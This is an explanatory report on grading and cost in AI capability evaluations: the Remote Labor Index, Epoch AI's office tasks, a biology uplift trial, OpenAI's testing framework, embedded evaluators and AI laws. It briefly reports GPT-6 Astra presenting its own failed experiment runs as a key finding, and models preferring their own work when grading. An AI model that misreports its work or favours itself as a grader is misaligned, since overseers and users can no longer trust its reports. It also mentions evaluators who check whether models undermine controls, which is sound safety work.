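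OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of its next major model, no longer included GDPval in its score tables. The section on professional work included AutomationBench, in which models carry out office tasks in simulated business software and a program checks the result. It also gave a score on the Intelligence Index, which had included the new version of GDPval-AA since June. Two months later, Artificial Analysis was reporting GDPval-AA separately and no longer counted it in the index. Programs and language models scored the remaining tests.

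Language models have therefore replaced expert graders in the regularly updated ranking based on GDPval's tasks, but it is less clear whether they have done so in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI rejected replacing experts with models in 2025, did not make its grading method clear in the April announcement, and then left the test out in September. Cost is a likely reason for using automated judges, but neither company has given it as the reason for these changes. Humans still grade other tests, including the Remote Labor Index, which is based on freelance projects.

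Experts still write tasks and help design scoring rules, but an automated judge also needs new checks whenever the models change. Texas had people grade a random sample of answers after it switched to automated scoring. A similar check on GDPval-AA, using 200 expert verdicts at OpenAI's estimate of $86 each, would cost only about $17,000, a tenth of the estimated cost of grading one model fully by hand. It would measure the judges' agreement with experts to within about 7 percentage points, enough to detect a judge that has become much worse but not to distinguish 66 percent agreement from 71 percent.

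## Hand grading in the Remote Labor Index and at Epoch AI

At least two other tests of professional work still relied on human graders in late 2026. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work.

### Two hundred and forty freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They also got permission to use some work they found elsewhere online. After discarding unsuitable projects, they had 240 left, including animated videos, floor plans, 3D product models, music and web games.

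Each project has a brief, the files needed to do the work, and the version a professional delivered. The professionals reported a median time of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. A few very large jobs pull the averages up to 28.9 hours and about $633.

The choice of projects both raises and lowers the scores. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require talking to clients or working in a team, which would probably have been hard for AI. They also left out content writing, because models could already do much of it. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

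### How evaluators judge the work

An evaluator reads the brief, looks at the professional's version and then opens the AI's files. They decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and, if so, whether it is as good as the professional's or better. If the professional's version has small flaws, the evaluator must tolerate similar ones in the AI's. Three evaluators judge each project independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

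Mazeika and colleagues chose human evaluators because judging the work means opening dozens of file types, often in complicated software, and they thought automated graders could not yet do this. They had also tried detailed rubrics for each project, but some work, especially in design, could satisfy the rubric and still look unprofessional.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time, compared with about 71 percent for GDPval's experts. But nearly all the work failed, so this figure has the same weakness as the high agreement on Vermont's "Outcomes" criterion. If each evaluator had passed 3 percent of the projects at random, two of them would have agreed about 94 percent of the time (0.97² + 0.03²).

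The researchers also checked the verdicts. They reviewed every pass, and two of them regraded 50 randomly chosen cases and found no acceptable work that the evaluators had rejected. This is reassuring, but the true rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as 5.8 percent, more than twice the best agent's score.

### From 2.5 percent to 41.3 percent

The table shows the best agent at launch and the main results since then. The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

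| Published | Model or agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The increase is far too large to be due to chance. With 240 projects, the 95 percent margin of error for a score of 41.3 percent is about 6 percentage points. Smaller differences, such as Opus 4.8's five-project lead over GPT-5.5, are less certain.

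Some of the improvement came from giving the agents more resources. At launch, they had a budget of $30 per project. By July they had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours per project. They could use more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticized their work until it approved it or the budget ran out.

The Center for AI Safety says that Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, runs the manual grading, but doesn't say who pays for it. It is also unclear who graded the November runs or paid for them. Most of the projects are private, so Anthropic presumably needed help from one of the index's creators.

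Grading took weeks in some cases and months in others. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), and the newsletter *Show me the money* listed its score three weeks later, on July 1. That was fast, especially since Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone on June 12 (Towards AI, *TAI #209*). The first published score was 16.1 percent, which Import AI (2026) also gave, and the center later listed 15.8 percent. GPT-5.5's score took longer, since OpenAI announced the model in April and its score came out with Fable 5's.

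Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 already included the model's score, so human grading doesn't have to delay results if the evaluators can start before the release.

### An automated judge that overrated new models

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its evaluators with an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both versions in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. Human evaluators had passed 3.3 percent of the work from four earlier agents, and the researchers adjusted the judge's pass mark until it passed about the same share. Then they tried the judge on two new models.

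| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

The judge was accurate for the old models because the researchers had tuned it to be accurate for them. It passed more than twice as much of the new models' work as human graders did. GDPval's automated grader may have the same problem.

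One architecture project shows how the judge could go wrong. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no textures. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this, and agents are still bad at using 3D software.

The center thinks the judge is still useful for tracking relative progress, because it ranked both new models well above the earlier ones. It would be less useful for comparing close competitors, since it put these two models only two projects apart.

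### Office work at Epoch AI

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his job to AI, and it failed all the tasks. *How close is AI to taking my job* argued that researchers should do more of this kind of subjective grading on real work, because ordinary benchmarks were all running into the same problems.

In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

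Epoch graded the results with rubrics based on what it expects of its own staff. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of 65 percent. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that a score of 65 percent is still a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from a person. The score also doesn't mean the models are 65 percent of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements first.

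Epoch published a second round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), on November 17. It again tested six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Two Claude models, however, analyzed a data center at the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is another reason to be careful about using models as graders.

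### The 17-point gap

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, but Fable was 17 points ahead when people graded their work. In October, Fable 5.1 also did better against GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's own tasks than on the index. The two tied on the tasks, while Astra led on the index by 169 to 166.

Hand grading can reveal mistakes in judgment that an answer key would miss. In October, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but put so much information in a chart that it was hard to read, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one.

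The size of the gap is uncertain because there were few tasks. Suppose that the November round also had 11 tasks and that the difference between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task (an invented figure). The typical error in the average difference would then be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points, and a gap of 17 points would probably be real. If the difference varied by 35 points instead, the typical error would be about 10.6 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

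Results also depend on the choice of tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. Epoch's result is good evidence that the index misses something about Epoch's kind of work, but it doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general.

### What it costs to grade one model

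Neither organization has published its grading costs, but rough estimates are possible. For the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators judge each of 240 projects, which makes 720 verdicts per model. In 2025 a verdict took 11.4 minutes on average. The estimates value an expert's time at about $47 an hour, based on GDPval's figure of $86 for 109 minutes.

This probably understates the cost for a model as good as Fable 5.2. Evaluators could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw, and in 2025 they usually found one quickly. Acceptable work takes longer because they have to check all of it. Mazeika and colleagues expected grading times to rise, and agreement to fall, as models improved. The second row of the table therefore assumes the grading time of GDPval's experts for each of the 99 projects that Fable 5.2 passed, and 11.4 minutes for each of the rest.

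The estimate for Epoch assumes that one researcher spends two to four hours on each of 11 tasks at $100 an hour, and both the hours per task and the hourly rate are guesses.

| Test and assumption | Hours of grading | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, all verdicts at the 2025 pace | 137 | $6,500 |
| Remote Labor Index, more time for work that passes | 620 | $29,000 |
| Remote Labor Index, all verdicts at GDPval's pace | 1,308 | $62,000 |
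| Epoch AI | 22 to 44 | $2,200 to $4,400 |

These amounts exclude the cost of writing tasks, training evaluators and checking their verdicts. They are well below the $170,000 estimated for GDPval, mainly because GDPval needs 1,980 verdicts per model.

Running the model can now cost as much as grading its work. In 2025 the AI's work cost an average of $2.34 per project, or about $560 for all 240. Fable 5 had a limit of $150 per project, so its work could have cost up to $36,000, though most projects probably cost less. An automated judge would therefore save a smaller share of the evaluation's total cost than in 2025.

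Scale Labs still calls manual grading "time-consuming and expensive" and says it makes frequent testing difficult. The main difficulty is probably finding suitable graders when they are needed, since $29,000 is a small expense for a company that develops leading models. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, and someone who can judge a floor plan may know little about music.

### Obstacles to repeating the tests

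Both tests depend on very few organizations or people. One company runs the grading for the Remote Labor Index, and Epoch AI has advertised for a researcher to choose the tasks, write the rubrics and regularly evaluate new models. If one person does most of this work, the grading standard could change when that person leaves. Epoch could guard against this by having the new grader rescore some old work, as Maryland did each year.

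Epoch also changes its tasks. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Dropping easy tasks keeps the test difficult but makes the averages harder to compare over time. For example, if a model scored 100 percent on that task and averaged 65 percent on 11 others, including it would raise the average to about 68 percent.

The Remote Labor Index reuses the same 240 projects, so it has published only 10 of them, to stop developers from training models on the rest. Results from Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made data, suggest that this precaution is sensible. Five models scored between 79 and 86 percent on GDPval's public tasks but only 58 to 65 percent on Mercor's private extension. Mercor's tasks may be harder, but that would not explain why Fable 5 came last of the five on the public tasks and first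 on the private ones.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts. Epoch AI rates the index "Not enough info" on the *Remote Labor Index* page of its benchmark directory.

Evaluators for the index also know which version came from the AI, and they are trained to watch for typical AI mistakes, such as nonsensical text in images. This hardly mattered when most of the AI's work was obviously bad. Now that many projects are close to acceptable, a suspicious evaluator might reject work from a model that they would have accepted from a person. Hiding which version came from the AI would help only partly, because experienced evaluators may recognize a model's style.

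The Remote Labor Index could measure this bias by hiring a second freelancer for each of 50 projects and showing evaluators the new work as if it came from an AI. At the average price of $633 per project, this would cost about $32,000. It would also show how often professionals pass the test, a rate that may be well below 100 percent.

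## Biology trials and safety tests on release schedules

The most expensive AI evaluations test people as well as models. An uplift trial compares people working with an AI model to people working without one, so the evaluator has to recruit participants, find them a place to work and wait for them to finish. The largest published trial of novices in a biology laboratory cost $1.9 million, about 11 times the estimated cost of grading one model on GDPval by hand.

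### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Developers and governments worry that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post that one of the trial's organizers wrote for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But a written test can't measure the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

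*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps in practice. The study recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. In one group, 77 people could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, with the usual filters against dangerous questions switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

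Participants worked on five tasks in the laboratory without a teacher, four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. The main outcome was whether they finished the three tasks that together formed a simplified version of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

| Share who succeeded | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three main tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
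| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no statistically significant difference to the main outcome, but with only nine successes, the estimate is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

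The other results mostly favored AI. The difference in success at growing cells was close to significant for all participants and significant for those with good attendance. People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and their group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The results suggest a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely.

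The trial had little statistical power because the tasks were harder than Hong and colleagues expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A larger trial could have done better. Suppose that AI doubles the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, and that the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the usual 5 percent level. By the standard formula, each group then needs about

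(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 250 people

That is 500 people in total, more than three times as many as took part in the actual trial. The actual trial cost about $12,400 per participant, so this one would cost up to $6.2 million, and probably less because many expenses don't depend on the number of participants.

Staff measured the samples with laboratory instruments, without knowing which group each came from, so disagreement between graders was not the problem here. Setting the pass marks still required judgment, and Hong and colleagues lowered one after the trial ended but before they knew how the two groups had done.

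### Eight months from start to publication

New models came out throughout the trial and while the researchers analyzed the data.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 26, 2025 | The trial begins with models including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 |
| August 7, 2025 | Participants get GPT-5 |
| August 18, 2025 | Participants get Claude Opus 4.1 |
| August 22, 2025 | The trial ends |
| November 19, 2025 | METR publishes an assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
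| January 2026 | Anthropic's guide to evaluations already discusses Claude Opus 4.5 |
| February 18, 2026 | Hong and colleagues publish their results |
| April 2026 | OpenAI announces GPT-5.5 |

Participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last four days, so the results mainly describe models that were already out in June 2025. Companies had replaced those models by the time the results were published. The trial's organizer, writing for METR, points out that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

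The organizer saw the shortage of staff who could run such a study as a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year. Two well-known written biology tests cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million to develop, so the trial's $1.9 million is not unusual. A developer can reuse a written test on each new model, but a trial needs people's time again.

The organizer proposes a trial of several models about every six months, to check whether the written tests that companies run on every model are still a good guide. Testing several models together would spread the cost, since adding a model is easy once the participants are there. But some models would be on sale for months before a trial covered them. The organizer accepts this only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do if it has published the model's weights, the numbers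 that let anyone run it.

Trials on a computer are faster, but they may measure something different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices spent up to 13 hours on the longest tasks, compared with 156 hours of scheduled laboratory time in the other trial. Those with AI did substantially better than those with only the internet. Both results may be right, because knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. A developer who ran only the computer trial would have got a more alarming result.

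### Automated tests first, slow tests on request

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out how the company rations slow tests. It covers risks of severe harm in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and it divides tests of these capabilities into two kinds. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests with a preset score at which OpenAI would suspect that a model is dangerous. "Deep dives" include laboratory studies, evaluations by outside organizations, and red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from a model.

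In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it was using automated tests because it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could "keep up with this faster cadence". It promised to continue expert-led deep dives to make sure the automated tests measured the right things.

Every model the framework covers undergoes the automated tests before release. A committee of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. The committee can recommend no further action if the scores are below the thresholds, or ask for a deep dive if it needs more evidence. When a model seems to warrant deeper testing, OpenAI will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible".

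The automated tests therefore help decide whether a deep dive takes place. This is reasonable if they tend to overstate the danger, as the written biology tests apparently did in 2025. It is risky if they miss a dangerous ability, because the committee would then have little reason to order a deep dive that could reveal the mistake. Regular deep dives on models with low scores would reduce this risk. OpenAI calls for "periodic" ones but doesn't give an interval.

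A year later, OpenAI kept much the same approach in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company still runs automated tests on models before release and treats red-teaming, expert consultations and outside evaluations as additional evidence.

### How much time testers get

Four days before OpenAI published the 2025 framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months, but testers had only days to evaluate o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved complained that the tests were less thorough and lacked resources.

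OpenAI's account of testing GPT-4o supports the claim that outside testers used to get more time. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company reports that more than 100 outside red-teamers had access to versions of the model for several months before its release in 2024.

Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, and credited automation, The Decoder reported. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies, that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. The reported "days" may therefore leave out some earlier work. Even so, a few days with the finished model would be too little time for most tests that need experts or participants.

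Early access can leave evaluators testing a less advanced model than the one released. TechBriefly (2025) reported that testers were alarmed because this had happened in some evaluations of OpenAI's models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that outsiders often got only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using a model internally. A company could satisfy both complaints only by giving evaluators access during training and then enough time with the finished model.

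The time pressure has continued. The newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* quotes a July 2026 memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that models were training faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly".

OpenAI has nevertheless continued to use outside experts. For GPT-5, it arranged independent tests of cyberattacks, deception and the planning of laboratory work, among other subjects. Testing a model's laboratory plans is much quicker than having 153 people carry out the work, but it doesn't answer the question that Hong and colleagues tried to answer.

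### Caution when a test can't settle the question

A developer can also avoid waiting for a slow trial by assuming a model is dangerous and giving it stronger safeguards. OpenAI writes in its 2026 framework that it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule the danger out.

The company made such a decision about cyberattacks in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that, after expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" abilities, the highest level in its framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's development. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September. The time between the warning and the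 announcement was less than participants in the biology trial spent in the laboratory.

This kind of caution is probably safer than releasing a model while a slow test is still running. But it doesn't show how dangerous the model is or whether the new safeguards are sufficient. If the fear is mistaken, the safeguards can needlessly block legitimate users. A company under commercial pressure might then want a trial to show that it can safely relax them.

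Both precautionary decisions and requests for deep dives depend on OpenAI's own staff, so it matters who they are. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team but agrees that separate leaders handle cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, and says they all report to its head of safety. This structure may put risk assessment closer to the engineers, but it could also leave no team with a full view of the risks.

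### Who pays the evaluators and who lets them in

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, and Sentinel Bio both helped fund the biology trial, and each had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders gave advice but had no authority over the design. However, the board had to authorize publication because the subject was sensitive. The researchers registered their plans in advance and analyzed the results without knowing which group was which, so a funder would have had trouble influencing the main result. Funders still help decide which trials take place.

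METR avoids one conflict of interest by refusing payment for its risk assessments. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that companies have provided only access to models and free use of them. METR therefore has to pay its staff with money from elsewhere. The New Standards Project did the same with foundation grants until they ran out. METR also depends on companies for access, which can give them some control over what it publishes. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report.

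Outside assessments don't cover every major release either. METR's list omits GPT-5.5, which OpenAI announced between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol the following June. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR instead assessed several companies at once, using their most capable internal models. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release anything. Like the proposed regular biology trials, this gives slow work a better chance of finishing.

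On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Three weeks later, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish a conclusion that the company might not have liked, but readers could not check much of the reasoning behind it.

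OpenAI followed on November 16 with a pilot involving METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and request delays. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had asked in September for time to fix problems before publication.

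Apollo Research's pilot will take 24 person-months of work, about half of what the biology trial took. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on later models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff plan to spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the quality of the company's alignment tests.

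Critics say OpenAI had promised more. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's staff, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

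In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. But he also calls the partners credible and welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it. That is also the program's weakness, since a company can usually end a program it started voluntarily.

### Does any law require a costly test?

Three state laws regulate the largest AI developers, but published summaries of the laws mention no requirement to run an uplift trial or any other specific test. California has required developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. New York will require the same from January 2027, and will also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). No Child Left Behind, by contrast, set the grades and subjects to be tested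 and the deadline for scores.

A published framework can turn a company's habits into public promises, but the company chooses what to promise. OpenAI's framework for California commits it to automated tests before release, but not to a laboratory study or outside evaluators for each model. Even if the state enforced every commitment, OpenAI could stop a costly test without violating the framework.

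Illinois goes further with a law that will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit leaves more time for slow work than a release schedule does. However, an auditor doesn't need to run a new trial to check whether a company followed its own procedures.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to test their models for risks and document the results, according to TechBriefly. OpenAI uses the same framework to comply with the accompanying code of practice and with California's rules, so it evidently thinks that automated tests, with expert evidence where needed, can satisfy both.

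US federal policy is harder to assess. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, says that the Trump administration uses a framework to evaluate which advanced models companies may release, and that almost nobody outside the government knows what is in it. The framework might require expert tests or trials.

Governments can also make outside testing harder. The US administration had asked developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It reversed that request by October 2026, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

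A law could make time for slow tests by requiring a minimum waiting period. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes requiring companies to test each new version of a powerful model for a fixed time before using it internally for anything else. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Ten days would allow some expert red-teaming but not a trial like the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where participants worked for eight weeks. Ninety days would allow such a trial and leave about a month for everything else, but only if the organizers had recruited the participants and prepared the laboratory before the model was ready.
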